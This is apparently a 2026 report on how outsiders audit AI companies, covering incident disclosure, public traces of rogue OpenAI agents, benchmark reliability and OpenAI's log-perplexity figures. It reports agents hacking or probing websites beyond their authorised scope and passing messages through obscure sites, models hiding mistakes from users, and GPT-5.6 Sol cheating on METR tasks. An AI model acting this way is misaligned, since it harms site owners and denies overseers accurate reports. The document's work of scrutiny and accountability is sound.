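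Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. The Index has seven indicators on monitoring after release, including a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws), a process for reporting flaws, and a published policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. In 2025 IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. OpenAI published detailed terms for its bug bounty, but Anthropic did not disclose key terms of its bounty. A company can meet the indicator on legal action by disclosing its policy, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that researchers are safe from a lawsuit.

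Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer said they give outside researchers credits towards the cost of using their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offer specialised access and roughly how many people have it. Credits pay for more queries, but Goyal and colleagues found that more queries can make up for a lack of deeper access in only some kinds of audit.

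Models can also change during a study. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not published a protocol for model versions and retirements. Researchers who use these companies' models may struggle to tell whether they are still testing the version they started with, and others may be unable to repeat the study later.

Researchers avoid most of these problems when they study models with public weights. Five companies in the Index, including Meta and DeepSeek, released the weights of their flagship models. Researchers can download a copy, inspect its internals, retrain it and keep the same version for years. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on such models, but the results may not apply to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose internals these researchers can't inspect.

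### Incidents found from public traces

Outsiders have learnt more about incidents than their limited access would suggest, because agents that use the internet leave traces on other people's websites. In November 2026 the press mentioned episodes that several groups of independent researchers had found through such traces before OpenAI disclosed them.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd made the first discovery while searching for unauthorised agent activity. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The site had received about ten edits in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, which also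 names Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen as members of the team. The activity began on 11 May, and by mid-June the agents were leaving each other answers to what seem to have been timed web-search tests.

The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half the usernames appeared to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs pointed to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site after the activity. Anyone can pick a username, and many companies use Azure, so neither the usernames nor the logs would be strong evidence alone.

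OpenAI initially said it could not respond meaningfully because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode within days, so the researchers had identified the right company.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also believed that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity at the time and shut the agents down. OpenAI said it left the episode out of its report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated. That is a reasonable reason to omit it from that report, but it doesn't explain why the company said nothing about the wiki elsewhere.

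Once the first group had published its data, other people could search for the same patterns. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his AI agent look for the odd names and phrases from the wiki, and he shared new sites within hours. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe the findings of six sets of investigators. The investigators' methods varied, but many looked for identical strings of text, matching usernames, or the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

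Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The investigators interviewed all agreed that there were more than ten, but Satter and Seetharaman could not verify each claim. Axios adds that the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The evidence that agents used many sites in this way is therefore fairly strong, but the exact number is less certain, as is OpenAI's link to any particular site.

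Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined thousands of public requests to urlquery.net, a web security service. They found that in May agents had probed the University of New Mexico's digital library and the data platform Data USA for weaknesses, apparently without success. In June agents met restrictions on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's main website and downloaded a public file from another of its servers. The agents were looking for ordinary data, not doing cybersecurity tasks, and tried more aggressive methods when they couldn't get it.

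Transluce's findings also cover a longer period than OpenAI's account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce found strong evidence of hacking attempts as early as March and some evidence of similar activity in mid-September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls.

Reports differ on how firmly Transluce tied these events to OpenAI. Nolan reports that the lab directly connected the Data USA and Australian health institute incidents to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Mint reports only a resemblance to a group of agents already linked to OpenAI. Mint's more cautious version is safer to rely on without OpenAI's own logs, which could settle the question.

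Public traces also miss serious events. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The Australian government made this public and said that OpenAI had informed it on 10 September, 84 days later. The portal held no individual medical records, but the intrusion succeeded, unlike most of the attempts that Transluce found.

Public traces aren't a fair way to compare companies either. OpenAI appears in them so often partly because many of its agents used names that revealed their origin. Another company's agents could have done the same things under ordinary usernames without anyone linking them to the company.

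More recent findings do involve other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report from October that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. None of these attempts was confirmed to have succeeded. Customers can run these models too, so identifying the model doesn't show who was responsible. In two other October reports, the volunteers could identify neither the model nor the operator.

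California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much outsiders have missed. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports the state's claim, made on 16 November, that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit. It also counts losses of control, so it is only roughly comparable with counts of affected websites. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

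### Public incident databases

Incident databases make it easier to look for patterns, but they can include only events that someone has reported. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies mainly on press coverage. Stanford HAI found that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing, which may mean that there are more incidents or that more people are looking for them.

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security services, has compiled 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

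Companies sometimes have good reason to delay publishing a weakness, since disclosing it before fixing it could help an attacker. This is a weaker reason for still withholding the model version months later. Without the version and the agent's instructions, an outside researcher can't try to reproduce an incident or find out whether a newer model has the same problem.

The ledger lists 59 incidents from the whole industry, fewer than the 80 that California attributes to OpenAI alone. The two lists use different definitions, but some of the gap is probably due to events that no outsider could have seen. OpenAI disclosed one such problem in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Those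 summaries were inside OpenAI's training system, where volunteers could not search for them.

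## Benchmark results and what is needed to check them

Outsiders can find benchmark scores far more easily than evidence from inside a company's training system, but they often can't check the scores because few companies publish the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Mistakes in these scores can affect safety. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company uses benchmark results in its deployment and safety decisions, and a flawed test can mislead it about what a model can do.

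### The best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The records covered 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and could then publish only the best result. They counted ten such versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. They didn't see the scores of these private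 versions, so they couldn't measure how much either company had gained.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A company that publishes only the top score picks the one with the largest upward error, so the published score will be about 2.0 s too high on average. The expected gain is 0.56 s for the best of two versions, 1.54 s for the best of ten and 2.25 s for the best of 50.

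To measure the noise in the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. (Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.) The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above the model's true score.

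*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, disputes how much this matters and points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap. LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, since two scores with a standard deviation of 10 points differ by about 11 points on average. But a company that can publish the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

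LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena objects that they chose the spread behind these numbers arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an s of about 5. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the gain would be about 19 points with 1,000 votes, the minimum in LMArena's September 2025 policy. A gain of 10 to 20 points from luck alone therefore fits both sides' data much better than a gain of 100.

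Versions of a model usually differ in quality, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that finding the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose. If true quality and random error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of 27 versions is expected to score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead reflects better quality. LMArena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before release with 3,000 from after, only about half of the excess due to luck remains. The site now marks scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

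Fresh votes gradually remove the luck, but readers still don't know how many versions a company tried or how the others did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this hides a useful sign of how well companies are building models. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, but companies have an understandable reason to keep unreleased products anonymous. Publishing only the number of versions tested would reveal much less and still let readers estimate how much of a lead might be luck.

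### Three time horizons for one model

Even a complete list of scores can mislead if the model cheated. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR measures a time horizon by giving a model coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

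METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
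|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The first estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, while the last puts it far above both. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success partly measures how well the model cheats. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

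A scoring program that checks only whether the final answer passes would have led to the highest estimate. To find the cheating, METR had to examine what the model did during its runs. A reviewer also needs to know the task, because an action that is cheating in one task may be allowed in another. METR ran the tests itself, and OpenAI gave it the raw chain of thought, which companies often hide from users. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, a guide for outside testers on setting up the scaffold of Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk.

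METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable judgment, but METR relied partly on OpenAI's figures when its own test failed.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public evidence, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

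### Two scores under two set-ups

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best result on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 62.7% with one scaffold, or "harness", and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. There was no suggestion that either score involved cheating. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

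The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

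OpenAI had argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI complained that the official harness understated the model's practical ability, which is fair because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

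ARC Prize originally chose a simple harness to measure the model's own intelligence and exclude the work people put into a custom system. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This gap is a good argument against harnesses with strategies for particular games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's settings, which help a model remember what it has done in any game.

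The 62.7% figure is better for comparing different companies' models. For a safety decision, the higher figure often matters more, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the set-up that works best. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage mixed the two kinds of figure by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

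Readers could correct this mistake because ARC Prize had published results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The other scores in OpenAI's launch post are harder to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI later said that the higher result came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

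OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it meant its changes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Some of the changes also favoured Anthropic's models. But according to a note on the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they also have the best-of-many problem.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of the change could be noise. If the test has 200 items, rates of 4.2% and 2% mean about eight and four mistakes, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it has 5,000, they mean 210 and 100 mistakes, and something in the model or the test has almost certainly changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark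 research at the data company Snorkel AI, doesn't find late changes surprising, but he wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

### Flawed and leaked test items

A score can also be wrong because the questions are bad or because the model has seen the answers. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model can't see.

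OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

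GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks, which means this material was in their training data. This is called contamination. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought reproduced a detail from the project's later release notes. The tests required that detail, but the problem description didn't include it.

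OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but retracted the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

The best model at the time passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. It must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents' review found broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. This is probably partly because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. In other tasks, a model could have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some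 models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, kept the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark unpublished to try to avoid contamination, but this didn't prevent mistakes in the problems themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, the share with errors was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore distorted estimates of the models' mathematical ability more than comparisons between models.

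FrontierMath caused a dispute over who could see its problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had stopped Epoch from saying so earlier. An Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't been told about the funding.

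OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Gary Marcus, a prominent industry critic, called the presentation of o3 manipulative and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Meyer reports no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check a verbal promise about secret training data.

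Epoch had one useful safeguard, a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. If a model scores much higher on problems its developer has seen than on equally difficult problems the developer hasn't seen, the higher score is probably inflated. Readers need both scores to check for this.

### Secret items and independent testers

Singh and colleagues provide further evidence for keeping test items secret. They trained a small model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site. With no Arena data, the model beat a rival 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of its training examples, it won 49.9% of the time, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live site, where people vote. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about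 Chatbot Arena's rankings, but it still shows that training on similar questions can raise a score without making a model better at other things.

The case for letting people inspect benchmark questions is that someone has to find the bad ones. OpenAI could audit both SWE-bench sets because it could read the tasks and run the tests. Other people can check its findings in the same way, which matters because OpenAI's own models are scored on these benchmarks. But publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. Publication is also not always necessary, since Epoch found FrontierMath's errors without releasing the problems. Confidential review by people outside the companies could therefore catch many errors while keeping the questions out of training data.

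An independent body can also run the private tests itself, as the nonprofit ARC Prize does for ARC-AGI-3. To test companies' models, it has to send the hidden tasks to their servers. It requires the companies not to retain the data but admits that some tasks may leak anyway. It compares scores on public and hidden tasks to look for signs of leakage, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

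ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies but discloses its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors can't delay publication. These terms matter because Epoch, also an outside organisation with a private test, had a contract that let OpenAI see most of the problems and keep the funding secret.

Published rules also let readers notice exceptions. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the hidden tasks to $10,000, but even the cheapest published Astra run cost $17,332. The policy also says that each score comes from a single run, so small gaps between scores may be due to chance. Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, a difference too small to show that less effort works better.

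Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmark largely avoids the choice between keeping problems secret and letting outsiders inspect them. It uses problems associated with Paul Erdős that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, so models had no published answers to memorise. Each model gets only one attempt per problem, so a company can't choose the best of many runs, and each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch links to transcripts and computer-checkable proofs where they are public. Few other fields have unsolved problems whose solutions are so easy to verify, so most safety tests will still need hidden items.

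### Matching the evidence to the claim

Safety scores need the same scrutiny as capability scores. OpenAI's launch post for Astra describes a new test, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. How much the 0% shows depends on the number of runs. As in the secret-loyalty experiment, zero cases in a few dozen runs would prove little, while zero in 3,000 would put the highest plausible true rate at about 0.1%. Readers would also need to know whether Astra ran without safeguards too, and whether its transcripts contain signs that it recognised it was being tested.

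The table sets out what an outsider would need to check five common kinds of claim.

| Claim | Score | Conditions | Number of attempts | Transcripts | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Both scores, with margins of error | Same scaffold, reasoning effort and budget | All versions and runs tested, including unpublished ones | A sample from each model | Evidence that neither model trained on them |
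| A model can do tasks of a given length or difficulty | Results for each level of difficulty | Tools, time limit and budget | Runs per task | Successful runs on the hardest tasks, to find cheating | The hardest tasks and their scoring rules |
| A model can't do something dangerous | Best result under any set-up | Safeguards off, with good tools | Enough to catch rare successes | Failed runs, to see why they failed | Confidential access, to judge whether they test the danger |
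| A model rarely misbehaves | Number of bad runs as well as the percentage | Which safeguards were on, and how closely the test resembles real use | Total number of runs | Flagged runs and a random sample, with the chain of thought | The scenarios and the definition of misbehaviour |
| A company didn't train on the test | Separate scores for items it has and hasn't seen | Same for both sets | All runs on both sets | Runs in which the model recalls details missing from the task | A hidden set, and a record of who had access |

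## Two internal measures the companies chose to publish

Benchmarks test what an existing model can do, but they reveal much less about how fast a company is improving its next model or how much of that work AI is doing. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. This rapid progress doesn't show whether research at Anthropic has become faster. Anthropic argues that showing this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

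Outsiders get little of that evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that what they do get comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Two such releases came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads and OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text.

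### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use further training and other techniques to turn it into something people can use.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average minus the logarithms of those probabilities:

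L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and L is 1.03. Most of that comes from the third token, which the model predicted badly.

Perplexity is e to the power of L. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) gives the example of a model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates; such a model has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The table converts OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention.

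| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects them to be "transformative" |

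The chart also includes an unreleased model. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

These scores are based on OpenAI's own code. According to Hindustan Times, the code is a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's post that he chose it because the company relies on these numbers most. He concedes that code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

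### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. He argues that new abilities have appeared as log-perplexity fell, and that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which score. Companies have to keep replacing their benchmarks as models improve, but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative.

Pachocki also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then came one after another. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change in a similar way as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. He expects the main forms of alignment auditing to become less reliable.

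Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to a first limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning. But Reuters pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also didn't suggest a value for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

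A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also covers gains in efficiency. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company that trains a better base model on the same chips would stay within a computing limit, but the model's perplexity would fall.

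Perplexity misses other kinds of progress, though. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements but doesn't name them.

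Mowshowitz also questions how much the drop in perplexity contributed to the sudden success in mathematics. Many things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time, so a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model can predict text very well and still repeat the mistakes in it.

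Pachocki admits that publishing the figures has given competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI may also benefit by setting the standard its rivals are measured against. That possibility is a good reason for someone other than OpenAI to choose the test data if the industry adopts the measure, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

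### What the curve reveals

Before this release, outsiders had to guess how OpenAI's models were related. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* described most of them as modifications of one another in a large family tree that OpenAI kept secret, and offered a best guess at its shape. Outsiders can now see from the curve roughly when the base models improved, and that OpenAI has a better base model than the ones it has released, though the curve doesn't reveal the whole tree.

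Some outside evidence supports the flat part of the curve. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). The article gives two reasons: OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a much larger run, and it had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch's researchers expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6, which roughly fits the steep improvement OpenAI reports for 2026.

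The curve can't show why pretraining sped up. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Outsiders can't check how large either part was.

The size of the improvement is also hard to judge because some of the text is impossible to predict. Two programmers may give the same variable different names, for example, and no model can always guess which name comes next. Log-perplexity therefore has a floor, but nobody knows its value. If the floor were zero, GPT-4 would have removed 8% of GPT-3.5's avoidable error, and the 0.76 model would have removed 16% of GPT-4's. If it were 0.65, the reductions would be 24% and 58%. Pachocki warns that progress will appear to slow near the floor even as small improvements in the score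 bring larger gains in ability.

### Doubts about the shape of the curve

Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's score would worsen from 0.91 to about 0.96. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide progress after GPT-4. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again.

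Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. The small sample is probably less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI scored every model on the same code. An unusually easy sample would lower all the scores and affect the trend less.

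More troublingly, something in the code may favour newer models. Programmers often copy code, so later training data could contain near-copies of the snapshot. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code, newer models may also have learned to imitate the earlier models' style. Someone with access could check by scoring the same models on other text.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's data, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train its model on OpenAI's internal code, yet the model did much better than GPT-4, which suggests that a score of around 0.82 doesn't require familiarity with that code. However, the two companies aren't fully independent. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame's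 *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft's result also doesn't verify the scores OpenAI gives for its own models.

Competitors can also learn from Microsoft's disclosure. Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2, apparently the same model, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. A rival can estimate from these figures and the score that about 600,000 chip-days are enough to match the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, at least with Microsoft's methods and data.

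### Comparing companies

Microsoft could compare its score directly with OpenAI's because it used the same data and the same tokeniser. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the data a special case and says that other companies may need to report bits per byte. This is the model's total prediction error on a text, converted to bits and divided by the text's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

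Suppose two companies score their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first model splits the text into 250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token, for a total of 200. The second splits it into 200 tokens and gets 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the text better, with 0.274 bits per byte against 0.289, even though its log-perplexity is worse.

Companies would still need common test data, and a single dataset can be misleading. A model trained mostly on code would do well on OpenAI's snapshot and might do poorly on legal or medical text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains instead of one mixed collection. A shared measure for safety limits could use the same approach, but the text would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on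 it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes other companies will publish their scores too. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs even if nobody can compare those scores with OpenAI's at first, because the trend within one company is useful. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspects the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic's speedup contains similar figures, but says he has no inside information.

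Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait. It recently sold shares to the public, and securities law restricts what it can say until its quiet period ends on 14 December. Mowshowitz adds that investors could ask why such an important number wasn't in the offering document and challenge every choice behind the number. Anthropic has also said it prefers to rely on tests of what models can do, although Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't proposed a specific alternative.

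### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

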